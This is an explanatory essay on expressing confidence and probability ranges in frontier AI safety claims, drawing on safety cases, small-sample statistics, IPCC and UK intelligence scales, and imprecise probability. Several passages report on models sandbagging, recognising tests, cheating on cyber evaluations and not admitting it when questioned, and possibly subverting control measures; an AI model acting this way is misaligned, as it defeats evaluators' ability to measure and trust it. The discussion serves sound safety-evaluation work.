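# Confidence terms and probability ranges for stating frontier AI safety claims

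## What a safety claim says and what can be doubted about it

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system, used in a stated way, keeps some harm below a stated or implied level. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, make such claims when they decide whether to continue training a model or to release it. Government institutes and scientific panels also make or check them. Few of these claims are certain, so people who rely on one need to know how sure its makers are. Confidence terms ("likely", "high confidence") and probability ranges ("between 1% and 10%") can express this, though people often give a single number instead because it is simpler. All three formats are difficult to use for advanced AI because data are scarce and experts have no agreed model of how the harm would arise.

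### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim on its own gives the reader nothing to check. A safety case supports the claim with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what must be true for the system to count as safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. The reader is meant to presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. The conclusion also has to concern outcomes rather than process, because a developer could truthfully write "We tested the model with the best available methods" about a dangerous model.

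Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aviation, defence and other industries followed, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases make anything safer, though most practitioners consider them effective and some critics think they create false assurance. AI developers are at an early stage with safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star", and by November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

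The simplest kind of safety case for an AI system rests on the argument that the system is unable to cause the harm, so there is no need to ask whether it would or whether safeguards would stop it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through one such inability argument, taken from a published template for cyber misuse. Its top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it, one that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks and one that it poses no risk of novel ones.

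### Probability in the claim, confidence in the argument

All of those claims are yes-or-no statements, and none of them can be made without reservation. A board member who reads "does not pose unacceptable risk" learns the authors' conclusion, but not whether they were highly confident in it or thought it was a close call.

A number can help in two places, the first of which is the safety claim itself. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective in which risk becomes unacceptable when the annual probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. The safety claim is then that the true probability is below that threshold. Anthropic likewise wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, though it judged a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible.

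However small the number inside the claim, a reader can still ask whether the argument for it is any good. That is the other place for a number. Barrett and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If past forecasts of sun have failed one time in twenty, the forecaster can add that she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% is a property of her forecasting, and it would attach just as well to a forecast that itself contained a probability. In their notation

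P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf)

where P_dss is the belief that the deployed system will be safe, P_c is the probability of safety that the claim asserts, and P_conf is the confidence in the supporting argument. They leave the function f open, but the formula makes a trade-off visible. A developer can claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all, which sets P_c at 1 and is hard to argue for. Or it can claim only that the chance of harm above some sum of money is at most a few percent, and argue for that much better. Someone who compares the two claims without looking at the arguments will prefer the first, perhaps wrongly.

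The analogy makes safety cases look better supported than they are in one respect. The forecaster can base her 95% on a long record of sunny and wet days. Nobody has a comparable record of frontier AI safety cases that turned out right or wrong, so P_conf has to be estimated another way, usually by judgement.

### A model that fails 300 times

Suppose evaluators have a model try a harmful task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, 300 times, and it fails every time. The developer would like to claim that the model cannot do the task. What do the 300 failures establish?

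One way to report 300 failures in 300 attempts is to give an upper limit on the model's success rate. If the attempts are independent and equally hard, and the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance equals 0.05 when p is 0.99%, or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 straight failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Medical researchers use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at 3/n after n trials without an event. For 300 trials, that is also 1%. Drug regulators ask for the same calculation when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The paper also warns that the limit can make some unobserved effects look more frequent than they are.

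Another answer is a point probability, a single number for the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. With no successes in 300 trials, that is 1/302, or 0.33%. The rule assumes that, before the test, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible.

The two figures do not conflict, since one is a limit and the other a best estimate. But the estimate depends heavily on its starting assumption. Another evaluator might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is wholly incapable of the task, and otherwise agree with Laplace. After the same 300 failures, her estimate would be 1/91,204, or about 0.001%, which is lower than his by a factor of 302.

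Even the limit depends on what counts as an attempt. If the 300 attempts are ten tasks run thirty times each, and every run of a task gives the same result, the evaluators have only ten independent results, and the 95% limit rises to about 26%. The limit is also a rate per attempt. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

These are ordinary statistical doubts, and better test design can deal with most of them. Neither the 1% nor the 0.33% figure accounts for two other doubts.

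One doubt is whether the tests resemble real use. They can understate the risk, since a criminal group may have better tools than the evaluators, more patience, and a person who steps in when the model gets stuck. They can also overstate it. In December 2026 The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported on a simulated network that had no human defenders, which presumably made it easier to attack than a guarded one. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that ran the test, still told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before.

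The other doubt is whether the model was trying. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed it among areas that could pose severe risks but for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the company's September 2026 guidelines add that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Asking the model is a weak check. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that AISI caught all five frontier models it examined cheating in its cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned. Cheating to pass a test is different from failing one on purpose, but it does show that a model's score can differ from its skill and that the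 model's own account may not reveal the difference.

More attempts tighten the limit but do not resolve either doubt. After 3,000 failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate, but if the model was holding back, that limit applies only to how often it succeeds while holding back. Medicine has a milder form of this problem, since a drug cannot act differently because it is in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not for the thoroughness of the search.

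Barrett and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety argument. A successful 301st attempt would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim that the model cannot do the task. A bug in the scoring script that recorded successes as failures would be an undermining defeater, because it would make the evidence unreliable. Sandbagging and unrealistic tests are undercutting defeaters, because the 300 failures happened but do not support the conclusion. The remedy is to write the missing premise into the safety case ("these tests represent real conditions") so that reviewers can challenge it, and then to find evidence for it.

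Feakins and colleagues go further and object to any case whose main support is that the developer looked for problems at the end and found none. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes among test planes is only one part of the argument. The objection is fair against a safety case that consists only of the 300 failures. The failures still have some value as evidence, but according to AISI, trusting a failed search for danger requires a positive argument that the search was reliable.

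### What "confidence" can mean

The word "confidence" has already done several jobs here, and a good deal of confusion in safety reporting comes from running them together.

The 95% in "95% upper limit" is a statistical confidence level, which describes the procedure used to compute the limit. If evaluators repeated the 300-attempt series many times and computed a limit each time, the limit would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the series. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 1%.

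That probability would be a degree of belief. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method Barrett and colleagues apply, use "confidence" in this sense, to mean the degree of belief in a safety case's top claim. Someone who accepts Laplace's starting assumption ends up 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, which happens to match the 95% confidence level. The evaluator who began with even odds on total inability ends up more than 99.9% sure, though the confidence level is still 95%.

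People also use "confidence" for a judgement on the quality of the evidence. A reviewer might report low confidence in the 300-attempt result because one team ran every test with one set of tools, without having any probability in mind. Assurance 2.0 includes a similar judgement, in which assessors weigh a piece of evidence and, if they find it weighty enough, proceed as if the premise it supports were true. Many safety engineers seem to prefer such judgements to numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite an interview study of 19 practitioners in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, one had a positive view, and five had no view or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone can reliably reduce qualitative information to a single value. The sample is small, and the one practitioner with a positive view had used such a method (Bayesian networks) and found that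 experts could give useful inputs to it.

A writer who says "we are 95% confident that the model is safe" might be reporting a calculation, a belief or an impression of the evidence. Readers cannot tell which unless the writer explains.

### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

The source of the uncertainty in a safety claim matters as much as its size. One source is chance. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of failing all 300 attempts. More attempts reduce this kind of uncertainty, and a confidence level is designed to express it.

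Another source of doubt is lack of knowledge. For example, evaluators may not know whether the model would succeed with better hacking tools. They could find out by building the tools and running the test again. Until they do, they can often give a defensible estimate, since they know how much such tools helped earlier models.

Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities that go into it. AISI gave an AI example in 2024 when it described strong disagreement among researchers about how likely frontier AI is to cause severe harm and how well particular safety methods work. One of its open questions was whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Two years of incidents and tests have added evidence that models break rules, but there is no agreed way to estimate the yearly probability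 of a catastrophe from that evidence. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in ten million per year using only a record without catastrophes would take about 30 million years of operation. Any probability given for such an event therefore depends on a model of how it would happen, and experts disagree about that model.

These conditions differ by degree. Better experiments may be able to settle whether a particular model sandbagged on a particular test, but the question of whether its successors will sandbag undetected is closer to deep uncertainty.

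### Alternatives to a point probability

Experts can give a single probability even when they are deeply uncertain, and a figure of 2% does not show whether it is based on 10,000 trials or a hunch. There are three main alternatives to a single number. Writers can use standardised words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does when it defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%. They can give a range, such as 0.1% to 5%, or more generally a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions consistent with the evidence. They can also attach a qualitative grade, such as low, medium or high confidence, to the finding or to the argument behind it.

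Anyone choosing among these ways of stating confidence needs to know what each conveys to the person deciding whether a model may be trained or released, and what its users should write when nobody can defend a probability.

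## What the standard scales of likelihood and confidence mean

The best-known scheme for expressing uncertainty in standard terms comes from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales. A confidence level grades how well the evidence supports a finding, and a likelihood term gives the probability of an outcome. UK intelligence analysts use a similar pair of scales but divide the probabilities differently.

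### From evidence to a confidence level

An IPCC author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (theory, observations, models, expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is strongest when several independent, high-quality lines of it agree. The team also rates agreement on the finding as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high.

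The last step takes judgement, because Mastrandrea and colleagues expect confidence to rise with evidence and agreement but allow different confidence levels for the same pair of ratings. When agreement is high and evidence is robust, the team states a confidence level or quantifies the uncertainty. When only one of the two has the top rating, the team does the same if it can, and otherwise reports the ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". When evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports only the ratings. These rules don't cover three of the nine combinations, including medium evidence with medium agreement, which is presumably common.

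Authors also have to write a "traceable account" in the chapter, so that a reader who doubts a grade can find the reasons for it. Groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

In this scheme, "high confidence" means that the team judges the finding to be well supported. Confidence levels do not correspond to probabilities such as 80%, and they are unrelated to the statistical confidence level in a "95% upper limit".

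### The likelihood terms

The likelihood scale expresses probability with seven standard terms, plus three that authors may use when appropriate ("extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely").

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50%, up to 100% |
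| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Every band except "about as likely as not" extends to 0% or 100%, so the narrower bands sit inside the wider ones. An author can truthfully call an outcome with a 97% probability extremely likely, very likely, likely or more likely than not. "Likely" on its own means only that the probability is at least about 66%. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so the difference between 65% and 67% is not meaningful. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give numbers, such as 90–95%, instead of these terms.

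They also warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". The term is for events with roughly even odds, such as a coin toss. Authors who know very little about a question should rate the evidence and agreement instead.

Safety claims mostly concern the bottom of the table, where a single band covers everything from 0 to 1%. Buhl and colleagues' sample threshold for a catastrophic event is one in ten million per year, which is 100,000 times smaller than 1%. A developer who met that threshold and one who missed it by a factor of 1,000 could both describe the event as "exceptionally unlikely".

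### When authors should give a number

Mastrandrea and colleagues set out six situations, from the least knowledge to the most, and tell authors how precise to be in each.

| What the authors can establish | What they should write |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or hard to measure | Ratings of evidence and agreement only, with an explanation of what the answer depends on |
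| The direction of a change, but not its size | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the ratings |
| An order of magnitude | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the ratings, with the assumptions stated |
| A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term, for which confidence should be high or very high |
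| A full probability distribution, or a set of them | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Uncertainties about an AI system fit this table fairly well. If earlier tests show that better hacking tools raise a model's success rate, but nobody knows by how much, evaluators can state the direction of the effect and grade their confidence in it. Whether future models will hide their abilities from testers is harder to answer and probably belongs in the first row, where authors should not give a confidence level. They would instead write something like "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the answer depends on.

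When IPCC authors can't defend a probability, they describe only the state of the evidence. A board deciding whether to release a model would get an honest description, but little help in weighing the risk.

### What the 2010 guidance changed

The IPCC's three working groups handled uncertainty differently in the Fourth Assessment. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) reports that the physical science group mostly used likelihood terms, the climate impacts group combined likelihood with confidence, and the mitigation group rated evidence and agreement. Confidence levels were still defined by probabilities then, and "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. "Very likely" meant the same probability, so the two scales overlapped by definition.

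In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, published *Climate change assessments*, a review of the IPCC. It particularly criticised the summary on climate impacts. Footprint News reported that the reviewers found the summary had given "high confidence" to some statements "for which there was little evidence", and had made others so vague that they were difficult to refute. The second complaint applies to safety claims too, because it is easy to be highly confident that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk" if nobody has said what counts as unacceptable.

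The Council recommended that authors give probabilities only when the outcome is well defined and the evidence is sufficient, and that they stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC responded by removing the odds from the confidence levels and requiring high confidence before authors assign a likelihood. It used the same guidance for the Sixth Assessment, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme.

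### The UK probability yardstick

Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a yardstick of probability words in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and an updated version is now used across UK intelligence assessment. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* describes it as the agreed standard for such work. The commonly published version has seven terms, each with an approximate probability range.

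| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

These bands don't overlap, and there are gaps between them. An analyst who estimates a probability of 97% has only one correct term, "almost certain", and readers can infer a fairly narrow range from it. An analyst who estimates 77% has to round up or down to reach a band. That probably does little harm, since few intelligence estimates are precise to within a couple of percentage points. For rare catastrophes, the yardstick is even coarser than the IPCC scale, because "remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in ten million.

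The IPCC scale also lets authors express caution by choosing a wider term, which the British scale does not. Suppose an IPCC team calculates a probability of 90% but suspects that its models share a flaw. It can write "likely" instead of "very likely", which widens the range without lowering the estimate, because both terms include 90%. A British analyst who moves from "highly likely" to "likely" lowers her estimate to between 55% and 75%. If she still believes the probability is 90%, she has to record her doubt separately.

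The Analytical Confidence Rating is one of two frameworks in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Analysts use these ratings to make clear the strengths and limitations of a judgement. The UK government adds that analytical confidence can explain how susceptible a judgement is to change, particularly if it concerns the future. This would be useful for AI evaluations, where the finding that a model fails at a task may hold only until somebody builds better tools for the model. The IPCC's confidence scale has no separate way to express that kind of doubt.

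### Can a finding be "very likely" with "low confidence"?

If a computer model gives an outcome a 92% chance, but the authors reporting that figure have little trust in the model, may they write "very likely (low confidence)"?

Mastrandrea and colleagues mostly rule out pairing a likelihood term with less than high confidence. Their guidance says that authors should assign a likelihood to an event only when they have high or very high confidence, and a likelihood term that stands alone implies that they do. But it also says that authors need not mention the confidence level if it is high or very high, which suggests that it could sometimes be lower. The Fifth Assessment did use a lower level when it described climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, as "very unlikely greater than 6°C (medium confidence)". Dethier (2023) uses this statement as an example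 in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*.

The phrase "very likely (low confidence)" is coherent if the likelihood term reports the result of a calculation and the confidence level describes how far the authors trust that calculation. It then means that the modelled probability is at least 90% but the authors don't much trust the model. If both terms describe how sure the authors are that the outcome will happen, the phrase is nearly contradictory.

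A more basic objection is that the scales overlap and the IPCC should not need both. *Uncertainty* cites two critics, Aven and Renn, who find the conceptual basis of risk and uncertainty in IPCC reports unclear. On the Bayesian view, a person's probability for a claim is her degree of belief in it given everything she knows, including what she knows about the models' flaws. If confidence also measures belief in the claim, a confidence level is a second probability stated without a number.

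The objection is right about belief, but confidence can instead measure the weight of the evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another may be bent and has never been tossed. A person could reasonably put the chance of heads at 50% for both. Ten new tosses of each would hardly change her estimate for the first coin but could change it a lot for the second. A confidence level is useful if it records this difference. This is awkward for IPCC authors, who must grade "the validity of a finding", which sounds like belief, by looking at evidence and agreement, which sounds like weight.

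Even a coherent pairing of likelihood and confidence terms can be hard to act on. Someone who reads "very likely (low confidence)" can't tell from either term whether to plan for a probability of 90% or 60%. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill have proposed attaching confidence to probability bands to resolve this, though *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not implement their model coherently.

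American intelligence agencies have explicit criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, but the National Intelligence University found that the agencies generally had not used these levels for their original purpose and that efforts to correct this had largely failed.

One solution is to make the confidence scale look less like a probability scale. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) describes one such proposal, from members of the IPCC's writing team, to replace the five confidence levels with five unranked labels for scientific understanding (limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust) and leave the likelihood terms unchanged. "Divergent" means that the evidence or the experts disagree, whereas "low confidence" could mean either that or that hardly anyone has studied the question.

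### What "likely" measures

Each likelihood term covers a fixed range of probabilities, but Dethier argues that the probabilities placed in these ranges are of different kinds.

His first example is the Fifth Assessment's statement that greenhouse gases "likely" caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The range comes from two studies that used classical statistics and reported 90% confidence intervals. Like the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate, these intervals describe a procedure. The Assessment uses the same words for its climate sensitivity figures, which come from Bayesian studies that start from prior assumptions and end with a probability for the quantity itself.

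The IPCC's Sixth Assessment even combined Bayesian and classical results in one estimate of human-caused warming in 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave a 90% interval of 0.89–1.17°C, a classical study gave 0.92–1.30°C, and a third study gave 0.94–1.22°C, also as 90% intervals. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely". It presumably chose this term over "very likely", which the 90% intervals might have suggested, to allow for errors that the studies did not capture. If so, the likelihood term partly served the purpose of a confidence level.

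Dethier concludes that a likelihood term expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to whichever method the authors consider best. On his reading, it is neither a long-run frequency nor anyone's degree of belief. He accepts that although this lets the IPCC compare results from many methods, it makes the practical implications harder for readers to judge. Someone deciding whether a harm is probable enough to justify a precaution needs to know how strongly to believe in the harm, and she can't learn that from "likely" as Dethier reads it.

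The two kinds of statistics often agree closely enough that the difference doesn't matter, but they can give different results, as they did for the model that failed 300 times. Both the classical calculation and Laplace's assumption support calling it "extremely likely" that the model's true success rate is below 1%, while the evaluator who began with even odds that the model could not do the task at all could write "virtually certain". A reader who sees only the term cannot tell which assumption it came from.

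### How authors use the scales

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the Fifth Assessment's volume on physical science, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The highest grades of certainty made up at most 8% of terms in any part of the volume they compared. They call this tone "remarkably conservative" for a field with such a strong consensus, and blame the guidance, the complexity of the research and pressure from politically motivated critics.

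The count doesn't quite prove that the authors were too cautious. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow them to state findings with overwhelming support as facts, without any qualifier, so the count leaves out some of the most certain statements. The bands are also wide, so a "likely" in the count could mean 70%, or 95% with a margin for unknown errors.

Later IPCC reports rely more on confidence levels. Confidence terms made up 79% of the calibrated terms in the summary of the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, 94% in the 2019 report on land and over 98% in the 2019 report on the oceans and ice. Ratings of evidence and agreement almost disappeared from the summaries, as did low-confidence findings, though the ratings remained common in the chapters.

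Fourteen people who wrote or oversaw the two 2019 reports explained in interviews how they had made such choices. Space in a summary is scarce, and governments want to know why they should read about a finding in which the authors have little confidence. Most interviewees derived confidence levels from evidence and agreement largely by formula, while two thought that a confidence level also committed the authors personally. Most saw likelihood as a model output that still required a judgement about the model, but one treated "very confident" and "very likely" as practically the same. One team had numerical glacier projections and reported them with "medium confidence" because the models were simple, but was unsure this was the right approach. Only two of the fourteen had worked on a physical science report, where likelihood terms are most common, so the interviews provide less evidence about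 that scale.

Leaving out low-confidence findings could be dangerous in a safety report, though it makes some sense in a climate summary. The main reason to worry about a model may be poorly understood, such as the possibility that it underperforms on purpose. *Uncertainty* describes a similar case at the IPCC, whose Fourth Assessment left out rapid changes in ice flow, though it noted the omission. People who build sea defences need to know about the high end of sea-level rise, even if nobody can put a good number on it. Mastrandrea and colleagues later encouraged authors to report such extreme outcomes, in words if numbers were not available.

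Standard terms also give interested parties something to argue about. When governments approved a Sixth Assessment summary line by line in 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to "dominant" because it was not a calibrated term, and Germany asked why authors had written "virtually certain" instead of stating the finding as fact. *Uncertainty* interprets the Saudi interventions partly as a way to slow the proceedings. The scale can also help authors, who can point to its definitions when asked to soften a finding. It might similarly help a safety team under pressure to approve a release.

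### The 300 failures on both scales

How would an evaluator report the 300 failed attempts in these terms? The answer depends a good deal on how she phrases the claim.

| Wording | Doubts it records | Doubts it drops |
|---|---|---|
| "It is extremely likely that the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts under test conditions." | Chance, and the limited number of attempts | Whether the attempts were independent, whether the tests resemble real use, whether the model was trying |
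| "The model cannot carry out the attack (low confidence)." | Weak support for the claim, for any reason | How many attempts there were, which weakness matters most, how probable the authors think the claim is |
| "Limited evidence that the model cannot carry out the attack; low agreement among experts." | Thin evidence, and disagreement about how to interpret it | How many attempts there were, how probable the claim is |

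After 3,000 failures, the evaluator could replace 1% with 0.1% in the likelihood wording. The confidence wording might not change, and it shouldn't if her main worry is sandbagging. A reader who sees only the likelihood wording would conclude that the safety claim had become ten times stronger.

The likelihood term also depends on how many attempts the claim covers. Laplace's 0.33% for the next attempt is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale. On the same assumption, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is about 25%, which is "unlikely". Because "unlikely" also applies to 0.33%, a board member who reads the term alone can't tell which figure it refers to.

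In a confidence rating, high agreement should mean that separate studies or experts reach the same conclusion. All 300 results agree, but they come from a single study, so they don't justify a rating of "limited evidence, high agreement" or the medium confidence an author might base on it.

A better wording would follow the IPCC's rule of judging the certainty of each finding separately when one depends on another. The evaluator could write, "If the model was trying, it is extremely likely that it succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts under test conditions. Evidence that it was trying is limited." Similarly, standards from the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) say that analysts may state when a judgement depends on an assumption and should understand what follows if the assumption is wrong. With another sentence on how realistic the tests were, this wording would cover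 all the main doubts. It still gives the board no overall probability, because nobody has put a number on the chance that the model was trying.

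## Probability intervals and sets of probabilities

An evaluator who can't give an exact probability that a model was trying on the tests may still be able to bound it. She might be willing to say that there is at most a 10% chance that the tests were misleading. A range lets her report that bound without making up an exact probability, and there is a fairly complete theory of how to revise ranges and make decisions with them.

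### Lower and upper probabilities

A probability interval gives a lower and an upper probability for one event, such as 1% to 5%. It usually comes from a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything. The lower probability of an event is the lowest figure that any member gives, and the upper probability is the highest. The upper probability that an attack succeeds equals 1 minus the lower probability that it fails, so an interval of 0% to 5% for success means the same as 95% to 100% for failure.

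When new evidence arrives, members who had given it a probability of zero leave the committee, and the rest update their probabilities using Bayes' rule. The new lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest of these updated probabilities.

A set of probability distributions can contain more information than the intervals taken from it. If nobody knows how a coin is biased, heads and tails both have an interval of 0 to 1, but every distribution in the set that puts heads at 80% puts tails at 20%. The two intervals alone don't show that connection. Similarly, if a safety report lists only intervals for several hazards, readers may not be able to tell which of the high figures could be true together.

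A set of probabilities can also represent the opinions of several real experts. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards would fail independently, but one puts the chance of each failure at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. Averaging their opinions gives each safeguard a 1/2 chance of failing and gives a 5/18 chance that both fail. If the safeguards were independent, the chance that both fail would be 1/4, so the average implies a link between them that neither expert believes in. Keeping the two opinions separate avoids this and gives a range of 1/9 to 4/9 for the chance that both fail.

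### Ranges as betting prices

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted a person's probability of "1% to 5%" in terms of the bets she would accept. For a ticket that pays £100 if the model's next attempt succeeds, her lower probability of 1% means she would pay at most £1, and her upper probability of 5% means she would sell the ticket for no less than £5. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

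Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting account of ordinary probability, assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. This makes the buying and selling prices equal, which gives a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* drops that assumption but still requires a person's prices to meet some basic conditions, such as never committing her to a bet that can only lose. Her prices meet these conditions exactly when her buying prices are the lower bounds of some set of probabilities. Refusing to name a single probability is therefore not irrational in itself, at least by the standard de Finetti used to defend single probabilities.

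A wide range can be honest or evasive. A developer who says "0 to 100%" can never be wrong. Some scoring methods partly solve this problem for single probabilities by giving forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they really believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring method that yields a single number can do this for ranges, so ranges are harder to evaluate afterwards.

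### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of the following bets pays the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. No single assignment of probabilities can justify both choices. Someone who prefers I to II must consider red more probable than blue. Adding yellow to both bets gives III and IV, so that person should also prefer III to IV. Someone who guesses that half of the 60 marbles are blue should be indifferent between I and II, and between III and IV.

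The choices make sense for a person who has a range of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning. That person prefers bet I to bet II because its lowest probability is 1/3 rather than 0, and bet IV to bet III because its lowest probability is 2/3 rather than 1/3.

A credal set also distinguishes between the two coins in the discussion of IPCC confidence levels, one tossed 10,000 times and the other never tossed. A single guess of 50% fits both coins, but the set gives a range close to 50% for the first and 0 to 100% for the second.

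Defenders of single probabilities reply that their theory also distinguishes the coins, because new tosses would change one estimate more than the other. This is correct, but the difference gives no reason to prefer betting on the first coin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead explain the choices in Ellsberg's example by people's suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Some experiments suggest that the Ellsberg pattern is rarer than researchers once thought. In AI testing, suspicion of rigging may be reasonable, since a model that can recognise a test may be able to influence the result.

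### The 300 failures as a range

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), Walley proposed a way to compute a probability range from test results. His main example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Statisticians call this method the imprecise beta model when there are only two outcomes, such as success and failure.

It builds on Laplace's rule, whose starting assumption is one member of a family called beta distributions. Two numbers identify each member. The first, t, is the success rate that the evaluator expects before any tests. The second, s, is the weight she gives to that expectation, measured in attempts. After a successes in N attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

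(a + st)/(N + s)

Laplace's rule has s = 2 and t = 1/2, which gives 1/302 after 300 failures. The imprecise beta model keeps s fixed but allows every t between 0 and 1. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, give the resulting bounds:

lower probability = a/(N + s)

upper probability = (a + s)/(N + s)

With no successes in 300 attempts and s = 2, the range is 0 to 2/302, or about 0 to 0.66%.

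The formulas work as if the evaluator had made two more attempts without seeing their outcomes. The lower bound counts both as failures, and the upper bound counts both as successes. Before any testing, these are the only attempts, so the range is 0 to 1. The two unseen attempts affect the range less as real results accumulate.

The range includes both Laplace's 0.33%, which lies in the middle, and the 0.001% from the evaluator who initially gave total inability a 50% chance. It is therefore more useful to a board than either estimate alone, because the board doesn't have to decide which starting assumption was right.

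The range depends on s, which no fact about the model determines. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests 1 or 2, partly so that the range includes the answers that standard Bayesian and classical methods give. With s close to 0, an evaluator learns too quickly, treating a single failure as near proof of inability, while with a very large s she hardly learns at all. With s = 10, the upper probability after 300 failures is 3.2%, about five times as high as with s = 2.

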